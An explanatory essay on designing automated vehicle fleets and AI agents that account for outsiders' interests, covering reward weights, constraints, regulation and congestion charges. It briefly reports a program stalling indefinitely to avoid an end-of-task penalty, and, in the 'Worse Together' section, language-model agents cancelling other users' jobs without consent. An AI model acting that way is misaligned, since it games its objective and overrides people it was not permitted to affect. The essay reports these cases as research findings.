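A single total can hide who bears the cost, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues worked out several alternatives. In their basic setting, a program finishes its own task before anyone else acts. It has a list of possible "value functions", each of which gives how well somebody could do from the situation the program leaves behind, and a probability for each. The program's reward includes its own result plus a "caring coefficient" times one of these quantities:

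| Quantity added | What it encourages | What the program must know about others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to others | The greatest total benefit, even if a few people lose | Everything that might be at stake, and how likely each possibility is |
| Worst possible value | Avoiding rare disasters | The possibilities, but not their probabilities |
| Expected value to the worst-off person | Helping whoever would end up with least | Which interests belong to whom, on a common scale |
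| Expected value, with no credit for gains | Leaving people no worse off than at the start | How well they would have done from the starting situation |

These rules can disagree completely. In this invented example, a fleet with no stake of its own can adopt either of two routing plans or leave traffic as it is. Three equal groups of commuters would have the following trips under each option.

| Option | Group 1 (minutes) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Rule that selects it |
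|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave traffic as it is | 15 | 20 | 30 | No credit for gains |
| Plan X | 9 | 16 | 32 | Expected value |
| Plan Y | 16 | 21 | 27 | Worst-off person |

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an ambulance is travelling with group 1. Under the worst-case rule, the fleet would judge every option by the ambulance's trip, as if the ambulance were certainly there, and choose plan X. That caution is worth having near a hospital, but elsewhere one far-fetched scenario on the list could determine everything the fleet does.

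Suppose the fleet on the two roads counts only the losses of individual outsiders, compared with an even split, and ignores their gains. Any weight of 0.5 or more then puts exactly 50 of its cars on A. The designer doesn't have to find the right weight, because a larger one no longer causes overshooting. But this works so well only because the even split was already the optimum. If traffic had started out badly arranged, the fleet would get no credit for making outsiders better off.

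Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their rewards in small grid worlds, where behaviour also changed in jumps. In one test, two programs each needed the only key to a workshop. Returning the key lost the first program one point and saved the second 90, so the first returned it if its reward gave the second's score any weight above 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first program let the other go first, which lost it eight points and gained the other eight. Small courtesies therefore need very little weight, and a large weight mostly adds sacrifices that produce no net gain.

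Giving one person a large weight in the objective can also hurt someone else. In a second test, a program that gave no weight to a garden's owner took a short cut through the garden. With a moderate weight on the owner, it went round. With ten times that weight, it built a fence at considerable loss to itself, and the fence forced a third party to take the long way too.

If the program is penalised for its effect on others only when it finishes, it may do better by never finishing, like the car that waited on the ramp indefinitely. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that adding a penalty for every step removes this incentive, provided the program doesn't discount future rewards and always has some way to finish.

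### Consideration as an angle

Research on driving often expresses the weight as an angle. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, gave each driver the objective

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

which makes w equal to tan φ, for angles between −90° and 90°.

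| Angle φ | Name | Equivalent weight w |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −1 |
| 0° | Egoistic | 0 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 1 |
| 90° | Altruistic | Only the other driver counts |

On the two roads, the fleet's behaviour would start to change at about 18°. The disruptive fleet that Jamróz and colleagues simulated, which gave human drivers' time a weight of −9, would be at −84°.

Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict people. Their software calculates how a driver would move at each possible angle, then picks the angle whose prediction best matches what the driver does. They tested it on recordings of 92 merges on a Californian highway. Treating every driver as egoistic cut the prediction error by 5 per cent compared with a model in which drivers ignore one another's reactions. Using the best fixed angle for each driver cut it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle from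 moment to moment cut it by 25 per cent.

That is good evidence that drivers' behaviour varies in this way, but not that each driver has a stable character. The angle seems to describe the manoeuvre at least as much as the person. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, became more prosocial for a few seconds to let another car in, and then became egoistic again.

Better predictions of other drivers also don't make the car considerate. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the automated car waited while two egoistic drivers passed, then turned in front of an altruistic one, who slowed down for it. Human drivers do the same, and the car has to turn at some point. But a fleet that could recognise generous drivers on every street could make them wait more often than everyone else.

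The user study in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* tested an automated car whose objective included the human driver's reward. Participants used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that had to swap lanes with the automated one before the road ended. A "selfishness factor" α set the weight on the automated car's own reward, and the human's reward got the remaining 1 − α. The human's reward therefore counted w = (1 − α)/α times as much as the car's own.

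| Selfishness α | Equivalent weight w | Human failed to change lane | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.0 | Only the human counts | 15.2% | 52.2% |

With only 325 trials in all, the smaller differences between failure rates amount to a few trials each. The merging times are more reliable. People changed lanes significantly faster when the automated car's α was 0.6 than when the car was fully selfish, and the car itself did at least as well.

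The setting in this planner determined both how much weight the car gave the human's goal and how much it predicted the human would pursue that goal. The selfish car planned as if the person would help it, and kept having to revise its plans. Some of the benefit at 0.6 may therefore have come from a more realistic forecast rather than from weighing the human's goal.

The completely selfless car's reward didn't include reaching its own lane, so it drifted between lanes even after the human had merged. Participants rated it the least considerate of the six cars.

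Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, also found that the best angle lies between selfish and selfless. They simulated a highway on which a merging car could get in only if several automated cars made room together. Some of those cars gave up time, but safety and traffic flow improved for the group. People's orientations vary widely and are hard to know, so the researchers relied on the automated cars to guide traffic towards a better result.

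### Rerunning the day without one car

In a city, a car on one street can delay somebody several streets away, so its designer needs a way to estimate the outsiders' part of the reward. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) combines a car's own delay with its marginal cost to society, using the same kind of angle. Psarou and colleagues obtained the marginal cost by brute force in their simulations of Ingolstadt and Provins. Each automated car tried to minimise

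own travel time + β × marginal cost

To calculate the marginal cost, the researchers simulated the day with every car, then simulated it again with one automated car removed and everyone else's route and departure time unchanged. They then added up the changes in the other drivers' travel times. They repeated this process for each automated car on each day of training.

The result of a run without the car is the same whichever route the car would have taken, so subtracting it doesn't change how the car's routes rank. The subtraction also removes delays that the car had no part in, which should make the reward easier to learn from.

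The next table compares travel times in Ingolstadt at a fleet share of 40 per cent with those before the fleet arrived. A positive number means shorter trips. The last row is approximate.

| Weight β | Human drivers | Fleet | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| 0.2 | −1.0% | +2.5% | +0.4% |

A weight of 0.1 removed more than a third of the human drivers' loss, a reduction about three times the spread between the three repeated runs. The fleet's gain rose by 0.05 percentage points, which Psarou and colleagues present as a small improvement. Because the spread was about 0.7 points, the safer conclusion is that this weight did the fleet no measurable harm. The improvement for everybody together, 0.38 points, is also within the spread. In Provins, which had 523 cars, the same weight again reduced the human drivers' loss.

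On the two roads, a weight of 0.1 would have changed nothing. Ingolstadt had 306 origin-destination pairs with four routes each, so some cars probably had two almost equally fast routes, and a small weight could change which one they took.

Human drivers were still 1 per cent worse off than before the fleet came, and larger weights helped them little compared with what the fleet lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gained them another 0.1 points, while the fleet lost 1.3. If the two groups' trips were similar in length, the fleet lost about nine minutes for each minute human drivers saved. With a weight of 0.5 in Ingolstadt and 1 in Provins, both the fleet and traffic as a whole did worse.

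That result is odd. A single planner with a weight of 0.2 would never give up more than 0.2 minutes of its own cars' time to save others one minute, and total travel time should be lowest at a weight of 1. The human drivers can't have caused the decline, since their habits were fixed. The more likely cause is that each of the 414 automated cars learned separately, and a larger β made its reward depend more on what hundreds of other cars happened to do that day. The results for large weights may therefore reflect this training method more than what a fleet must give up to take outsiders into account.

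### Sympathy or teamwork?

The marginal cost in this reward includes delays to other fleet cars as well as to human drivers. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) uses "sympathy" for altruism towards people and "cooperation" for altruism among automated cars. The distinction matters here because each selfish car in Ingolstadt minimised its own travel time, not the fleet's total. The cars could therefore get in one another's way, and cooperation alone might have helped them.

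In an earlier study, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, tested both versions. They simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes, then automated ten of the cars. With selfish rewards, human drivers' trips averaged 64 to 70 seconds, depending on the learning algorithm. The average fell to 51 or 52 seconds whether the rewards counted delays to everybody or only delays to the automated cars.

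In that network the same route was best for each driver and for traffic as a whole, so there was no conflict of interest to resolve. The selfish cars had failed to learn the best route, and the richer reward helped them find it.

The researchers also tried a map of Saint-Arnoult, where the two interests diverge, with ten automated cars among 111. Counting everybody's delays shortened the fleet's combined travel time by about seven seconds, mostly because of a single car. The total for all drivers fell by only five seconds, so the human drivers' combined time rose by about two seconds. These changes are all too small to distinguish from chance. The Ingolstadt results are better evidence that outsiders can benefit, but without a run in which the cars counted only one another, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from counting outsiders' delays.

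### A few cars that bear the cost

Rerunning the day for each of 414 cars over 10,000 days of training took about 4.1 million extra simulations. To reduce that number, Psarou and colleagues gave the considerate reward only to the most influential cars and left the others with a selfish one. They identified the influential cars by sampling 800,000 combinations of everyone's routes and measuring how much total travel time varied with each car's choice.

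| Cars with the considerate reward | Human drivers | Considerate cars | Selfish cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | – |
| Most influential 40% | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| Most influential 10% | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
| Random 10% | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |

When 40 per cent of the cars were considerate, human drivers kept about two-thirds of the benefit, and the fleet needed about 40 per cent fewer extra simulations, counting those used to rank the cars. When only the top-ranked 10 per cent were considerate, those cars were slightly slower than before the fleet existed, while the selfish ones gained more than 4 per cent. On these figures, the fleet's good behaviour slows a small group of passengers, and most of the benefit goes to the company's other passengers.

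The contrast may overstate how much the most influential cars lose. They make different trips from the rest and might have gained less than average even with selfish routing, but the table lacks that comparison. Still, an operator that adopted this scheme would owe its passengers an explanation, because a commuter whose trip was influential would get a slow route every morning.

All these results assume that human drivers have stopped adapting. When a considerate car left a crowded street in the simulations, nobody took its place, though in reality some people surely would. In the two-road example, if outsiders always switched to the faster road, they would cancel out whatever the fleet's 100 cars did, and changing the weight given to outsiders would not affect anyone's trip. The simulations also don't show whether the cars' training would hold up once people changed their habits, or whether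 a considerate fleet could then do harm.

### Learning what outsiders want

Travel time is the easy case because software can measure it and nearly everyone wants less of it. But a minute matters more to someone on the way to an operation than to someone going shopping, and some complaints, like Chuck Hudson's in Westchester about sleep, aren't about travel time at all. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales and that it is hard to choose weights that make them comparable.

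One approach is to infer preferences from behaviour, as Schwarting and colleagues did by learning drivers' rewards from recorded traffic. This method can't reveal anything about people who don't drive. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) adds that drivers usually can't observe where another vehicle is trying to go, so they can realistically consider only interests they can infer, such as safety and comfort. It also argues against putting motives on a single scale, since a reckless driver who cares little about anyone, including himself, is different from a selfish one.

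*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a program that learns how good each situation is for itself. The program then constructs an imaginary situation in which it has swapped positions with somebody else, rates that by its own standards, and adds the rating to its objective. In one test, a simulated robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because a selfish robot that injured the cat had removed the only danger in the room.

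The method needs no data about the cat, but it assumes that the same things are bad for the cat and the robot. Bussmann and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for physical harm but doubtful for goals that only one party has. A taxi that imagined itself in a cyclist's place might learn to avoid a collision, but imagining itself in Hudson's place wouldn't teach it to avoid sounding reversing alarms at one in the morning, because a taxi doesn't need sleep.

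For such harms, somebody has to ask the people affected and turn their answers into numbers. A crude penalty for each night-time stop on a residential street would probably help Hudson more than a sophisticated model of his preferences.

### Who sets the weight?

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could choose the car's angle, or that it could change with the situation, becoming more competitive during a merge. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* suggests that riders could choose a more considerate car and switch to a less considerate one when pressed for time. This makes sense for comfort but protects outsiders poorly, because the person choosing the weight given to others gains from a low one, and most commuters are pressed for time every morning.

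An operator has much the same problem. On the two roads, raising the weight from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 minutes to its passengers' average trip, so a rival that keeps the weight at 0 can offer a faster ride. The Ingolstadt results suggest that a small first increase can come with almost no loss to the operator, which might therefore make it voluntarily. Larger increases would probably require a rule that applies to every company.

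A public authority could require fleets to give outsiders' travel time a weight of 1, on the grounds that the roads belong to everybody. Observing a fleet's behaviour may not be enough to check compliance, because a fleet that sends all 100 cars to A could be using any weight from zero to one third, or even a negative weight. An inspector would need to see the objective, or test the software on cases in which a small delay to the fleet would save outsiders a great deal of time.

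### One agent for everybody, or one each

Another way to count people is to make them all clients of the same software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Several users shared a limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all of them, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table shows how two of Anthropic's models performed in three of the four settings.

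| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent clinic appointments, success rate when information came in over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
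| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Much of the damage came from inaction and poor communication. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent often committed without having received it. Some agents also put their own user first. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a good total again hid the fact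 that some people had reason to complain.

Unlike the separate agents, the coordinator served everybody and received everybody's requests directly, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap came from the objective. The remedies tested in the software queue give a clue. Separate agents there had merged changes in order of importance no more than half the time. Once Paliskara and colleagues told them the order of priority, Opus 5 agents matched or beat the coordinator without anyone in charge, and Sonnet 5 agents did so when also told to drop the least important change. Telling an agent how much other users' work matters is close to giving that work a weight in its objective, and here it worked about as well as using one coordinator.

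Serving everybody with one agent has its own difficulties. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that most language model agents implicitly serve one dominant user. When they gave leading models several users with conflicting aims, the models often failed to keep their priorities stable and violated users' privacy more as conversations went on. Such privacy violations could be serious in a coordinator for rival taxi companies, which would hold all of their passengers' destinations.

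A shared agent also doesn't count people who aren't its users. In the clinic, every urgent appointment displaced a patient who already had one. The researchers counted a booking as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment, so the score included that patient even though they weren't one of the agent's users.

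## Can a limit on harm replace a weight in the objective?

The clinic experiment required that every displaced patient get a new appointment. This condition differs from a weight because no benefit to the new patient could make up for breaking it. A fleet can similarly optimise for its own goal as long as the harm to outsiders stays below a stated cap, which engineers call constrained optimisation. This approach is attractive because a city can state how much delay it will accept without first deciding what a minute of an outsider's time is worth.

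### Letting the software find the weight

In the earlier example, 900 drivers split evenly between roads A and B out of habit. If the fleet sends f of its 100 cars to A, these outsiders' mean trip takes 17.25 + f/200 minutes. If the city caps that mean at 17.5 minutes, which is what it would be if people drove the fleet's cars, the fleet can send at most 50 cars to A. It would send more without the cap, so it sends 50. Giving outsiders' time a weight of 1 had the same result.

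To train software under a cap, researchers usually let the weight change during training and call it a multiplier, λ. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a simulated car to cross a junction, uses the standard update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − cap))

The step size α sets how fast the multiplier moves. While the cost is above the cap, λ rises and the software gives the capped cost more weight. Once the cost is below the cap, λ falls again, but never below zero. On the two roads, with a step size of 2 and the cost measured as the outsiders' mean trip, training would go like this:

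| Round | Multiplier λ | Fleet cars on A | Outsiders' mean trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 17.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 88 | 17.69 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 59 | 17.55 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 52 | 17.51 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 51 | 17.50 |

Nobody told the software that the right weight was 1. It found the weight from the cap.

A step size of 6 would be too large. The multiplier would end up alternating between about 0.3 and 1.8, and the whole fleet would switch between A and B every round. Outsiders' trips would average 17.75 minutes in one round and 17.25 in the next. The long-run average would be exactly 17.5, so the fleet would meet the cap on average but break it every other round.

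This weakness can arise even with good step sizes. The usual method caps the average harm over a whole trip, so a car can make up for one dangerous moment with many safe ones. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two stricter methods. One learns a separate multiplier for each situation. The other adds a safety layer that checks each action before the car carries it out and, if the predicted harm is too high, substitutes the closest action that meets the limit. The in-car program near Nashville protected safety in a similar way, by always using the lowest of three accelerations.

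Setting the multiplier λ also requires a good estimate of how far the limits will be broken, which software often lacks early in training. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) therefore trains a separate program to predict this for traffic lights and uses its predictions to adjust λ.

### A fixed cap on a busy day

Even if a cap and a weight give the same result one day, they can differ the next. The table shows the effect of a 17.5-minute cap if the number of outsiders changes and they still split evenly.

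| Outsiders | Mean trips the fleet can bring about (minutes) | Multiplier | Fleet cars on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16.5 to 17.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 900 | 17.25 to 17.75 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 to 18.5 | Rises without limit | 0 |

The multiplier is a useful warning sign. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) interprets it the same way for a single car. Zero means the limit isn't affecting the car's behaviour, a finite nonzero value means the car is right at the limit, and an infinite value means it cannot meet the limit.

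On the quiet day, the fleet behaves as if it were fully self-interested. It delays outsiders by half a minute compared with sending its cars to B, which the cap allows because harm below the limit carries no penalty. On the busy day, it sends every car to B and still breaks the cap. With a weight of 1, it would have sent 33 cars to A, saving each passenger an average of two minutes and delaying each outsider by ten seconds.

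The city could instead cap the *extra* delay, which is how much longer a trip takes than it would if people drove the fleet's cars. This solves the problem in principle, but somebody has to estimate the baseline every day.

### Rules that nobody may lose

A stricter city might require that no outsider lose any time compared with the even split. Sending a 51st car to A would delay each of the 450 outsiders there by 1.2 seconds. Sending only 49 would put an extra car on B and delay each outsider there by 0.6 seconds. The rule therefore forces the fleet to send exactly 50 cars to A.

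In this example the fleet happens to be frozen at the best possible split. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of drivers started on A. A self-interested fleet would move all its cars to B, saving 1,248 driver-minutes in total. The 720 outsiders on A would each save 1.6 minutes, but the 180 on B would each lose 0.8. The no-loss rule would forbid even the first car from moving, while a cap on the outsiders' mean would allow the whole move despite the loss to those 180.

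The choice of baseline can make a no-loss rule even stricter. If outsiders must do as well as they would with the fleet off the road, the fleet cannot run any cars, because every car slows somebody down.

If the rule tolerates a loss of up to 12 seconds for each outsider, the fleet can send between 30 and 60 cars to A, and it will send 60. The 450 outsiders on A then lose 90 minutes in total, while those on B gain 45. Tolerances also add up across companies. If ten operators may each delay a driver by 12 seconds, the driver can lose two minutes every morning without any operator breaking the rule.

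### Which harm to cap

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that traditional safe reinforcement learning caps the expected total cost, which is an average. A designer can also cap the delay to the worst-off group, or the probability of something serious, such as blocking an ambulance. In an invented example, a fleet considers only the plans that stay within the caps and chooses the one with the shortest trips for its own passengers.

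| Plan | Fleet's mean trip (minutes) | Outsiders' mean delay (minutes) | Worst-off group's delay (minutes) | Daily chance of blocking an ambulance | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3% | Mean delay at most 0.5 |
| Q | 15 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2% | Worst-off group's delay at most 1 |
| R | 16 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5% | Chance at most 1% |
| S | 18 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2% | All three caps |
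| T | 25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1% | Lowest chance first, whatever the cost |

A cap on any one measure leaves the fleet free to do badly on the other two. A cap on the probability of harm also treats a one-minute ambulance delay the same as a thirty-minute one. Some researchers therefore cap the conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst few per cent of cases, which reflects how severe those cases are.

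Plan T comes from a strict priority ordering, in which the fleet considers a lower goal only to break ties on a higher one. This protects the most important goal completely, but exact ties hardly ever happen, so the lower goals have almost no influence. Plan T delays every passenger by seven minutes more than plan S, and also delays outsiders more, to reduce how often the fleet blocks an ambulance from once in 500 days to once in 1,000. A more sensible ordering would treat any chance of blocking an ambulance below 0.5 or 1 per cent as good enough, then move on to the next goal. If that goal were to reduce the worst-off group's delay, the fleet would choose plan S.

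### Limits in simulated traffic

Research on constrained learning for cars has mostly capped danger rather than delay to other people. *BAP-SRL* tested its car at one junction with traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to go straight on, turn left or turn right among other traffic while keeping to several safety thresholds, each with its own multiplier. *CRLLK* (2025) replaced hand-tuned weights with one multiplier for straying from the lane and another for collisions. It reports that its car drove further and more reliably than cars trained by traditional methods. The same methods could cap outsiders' delay, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

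The closest test of a strict limit against a weight concerns bus lanes, and it used conventional optimisation instead of learning. Earlier work had treated the buses' movements as fixed, so automated cars could use the bus lane only where they didn't disturb a bus. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Bus Lane Strategy*, gave buses a weight instead, and minimised

ω × buses' mean travel time + (1 − ω) × cars' mean travel time

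A control centre picked which automated cars could enter the bus lane. It kept some in the ordinary lanes because an automated car that times its approach to a green light saves the human drivers behind it from having to stop. In simulation, the average travel time of all private cars fell by 14 per cent when 20 per cent of cars were automated, and by 20 per cent when 40 per cent were. Buses were delayed by at most 0.6 seconds.

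For a bus with 40 passengers, a delay of 0.6 seconds adds up to 24 seconds of people's time, which seems a very small loss compared with the cars' gain. A rule that no bus may lose any time would have forbidden it. However, Li and colleagues compared their method with a lane reserved for buses, not with a version that enforced this rule, so nobody can tell how much of the cars' gain depended on delaying buses by fractions of a second.

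### Careful and competent driving

The law has long limited what drivers may do to one another. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles, under which driverless cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and should make the roads safer overall. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

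The standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft sets no numerical target for crashes, mainly because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce meaningful statistics. A company would need about three million miles without a serious crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car has fewer than one per million miles. Examiners will instead judge the car's behaviour, such as how it anticipates hazards.

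The principle that driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" resembles a cap on harm to the worst-off group. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so if total injuries fell from 100 to 60 while cyclists' injuries rose from 10 to 12, the minister would have to decide whether the principle allowed it. Waymo's American figures, which the consultation cites, suggest that this conflict need not arise. They show 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

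None of the ten principles mentions delay or congestion. The cars must obey traffic law, which covers illegal obstruction, but a fleet can send all 100 cars down road A without breaking that law. Local government may fill part of the gap. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes traffic and congestion among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, alongside road danger and emergency services.

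Other countries are adopting similar safety standards. A United Nations regulation that could come into force in early 2027 would require driverless systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

### California's rules on blocked roads

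California's rules deal more directly with other people's time. Several of them carry out AB 1777, a 2024 law passed after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A blackout in the city on 20 December 2025 showed how large the problem could get. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

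The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced the state's new rules in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Staff must answer within 30 seconds | How long the car then takes to move |
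| Emergency zones | The company must order its cars out within two minutes of a message | Obstruction before officials send the message |
| Police notices | Traffic violations that an officer sees | Lawful driving that delays others |
| Reports of immobilised cars | Cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them | Cars that stop and later continue by themselves |
| Reports of hard braking | Hard braking by cars under a testing permit, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Braking that the car forces on somebody else |

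Depending on the definition of an immobilised car, many of the 1,593 stops might not count, because Waymo's cars ultimately finished their trips after the blackout. The braking reports also miss some effects on other drivers. When a self-driving car squeezes into a small gap, the human driver behind it brakes, but the car's own record looks smooth.

Police notices carry no set penalty, and the California Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with them. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of a few hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company, but that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. Waymo's parking fines support his first point. The company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, as Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped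 With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. At about $115 a ticket, the fine acts as a price for illegal parking rather than a limit on it.

The DMV's stronger power is to restrict a permit. Previously it could only suspend or revoke one, and it seldom did either. It can now cut the size of a fleet or limit where, when and how fast the cars drive, then lift the restriction after the company fixes the problem. The restriction works a little like a multiplier that rises while the operator is over the limit and falls afterwards.

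The department used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped using freeways in every other market too. The restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A restriction like this applies to the whole fleet at once, and a company cannot pay to ignore it.

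These rules work best on events that an officer, a dispatcher or a sensor can record. If a stranded taxi holds up 20 drivers for ten minutes, together they lose 200 minutes, and California will get a report. The self-interested fleet on road A delays 900 outsiders by an average of 15 seconds each, or 225 minutes in total, every morning. This breaks no rule in California or in the British draft. Showing that the operator had exceeded a legal cap on such delay would take the months of switching the fleet's program on and off described earlier.

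## Can a price make a fleet account for the harm it does?

A city could charge a fleet for the delay it causes instead of capping that delay. Under a corrective charge, each user pays the marginal cost they impose on others, so the best choice for everybody is also the cheapest one for the user.

### How the charge works

Suppose all 1,000 drivers on roads A and B choose for themselves and value their time at $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute. At the system optimum of 500 cars on each road, one more car delays the other drivers by a total of 10 minutes on A and 5 on B. The city therefore charges $3.00 for A and $1.50 for B. A trip on A takes 15 minutes and carries a charge worth another 10, while a trip on B takes 20 minutes and carries a charge worth another 5. Both come to 25 minutes, so nobody gains by switching, and the split stays at the optimum without a planner.

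Drivers may still hate the charge. Every trip took 18.33 minutes before it was introduced and now takes the equivalent of 25 minutes, counting any charge paid, so each driver is $2.00 worse off. The city collects $2,250 every morning. If it returns $2.25 to each driver, everyone ends up 25 cents better off than before the charge, but if it wastes the money, they all remain $2.00 worse off.

Only the difference between the two charges affects which road people take. Charging $1.50 on A and nothing on B would produce the same traffic and collect a third as much. The higher charges have an advantage if some people might choose not to travel, because they also make drivers on B pay for the delay they cause.

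### Why a fleet needs a different charge

These charges suit lone drivers, but a fleet already counts the delay its cars cause one another. Take again the fleet of 100 cars, f of them on A, and the 900 outsiders who split evenly out of habit. Each fleet car costs the outsiders 9 minutes in total on A and 4.5 on B. If the fleet pays charges worth those amounts, it minimises

2,050 − 7.5f + 0.03f² + 9f + 4.5(100 − f) = 2,500 − 3f + 0.03f²

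which is lowest at f = 50, the optimum. With the standard charges of 10 and 5, the fleet sends only about 42 cars to A. It is paying for part of the delay twice, once in its own passengers' time and once in money.

At the optimum, the fleet has a tenth of the cars on each road and so bears a tenth of the delay. The right charge for each of its cars is

(1 − fleet's share of the cars on the road) × standard charge

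The correction hardly matters for this fleet, because the standard charges leave total travel time only 2 minutes above the optimum. With no charge, it is 75 minutes above. The next table shows larger fleets, with the remaining drivers still split evenly.

| Fleet size | Right charges on A and B (minutes' worth) | Time wasted with no charge (minutes) | Time wasted with standard charges (minutes) |
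|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 and 4.5 | 75 | 2 |
| 500 | 5 and 2.5 | 52 | 52 |
| 900 | 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 169 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 208 |

In this example, once the fleet makes up more than half the traffic, the standard charges do more harm than having no charge. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) describes a related problem when each user is large enough to affect traffic. Standard charges make the optimum one possible equilibrium, but there may be others, and in the worst case these are worse than anything that would happen without charges. This worst case depends on choosing the least favourable network. On a fixed network, the problem fades as the number of users grows.

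### The same dispute at airports

Economists have argued for decades about this discount at airports, where one airline often runs a large share of the flights and its planes delay one another. *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports* (Brueckner and Van Dender, 2007) presents both sides in a single model. If each airline takes its rivals' schedules as fixed, it should pay only for the delay it causes other airlines. An airline with 80 per cent of the flights would pay a fifth of the standard charge, and a rival with the other 20 per cent would pay four-fifths.

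The economist Joseph Daniel objected that the rivals' schedules aren't fixed. When the dominant airline drops a flight at a busy hour, small airlines add flights until the delays are as long as before. The dominant airline gains nothing by cutting flights, so it doesn't, and it should pay the full charge. Brueckner and Van Dender found that Daniel was right if the small airlines ignore their own effect on congestion and passengers see all airlines as interchangeable. If passengers prefer one airline, perhaps because they collect its frequent-flyer points, rivals replace only some of the flights it drops, and the right charge is somewhere in between.

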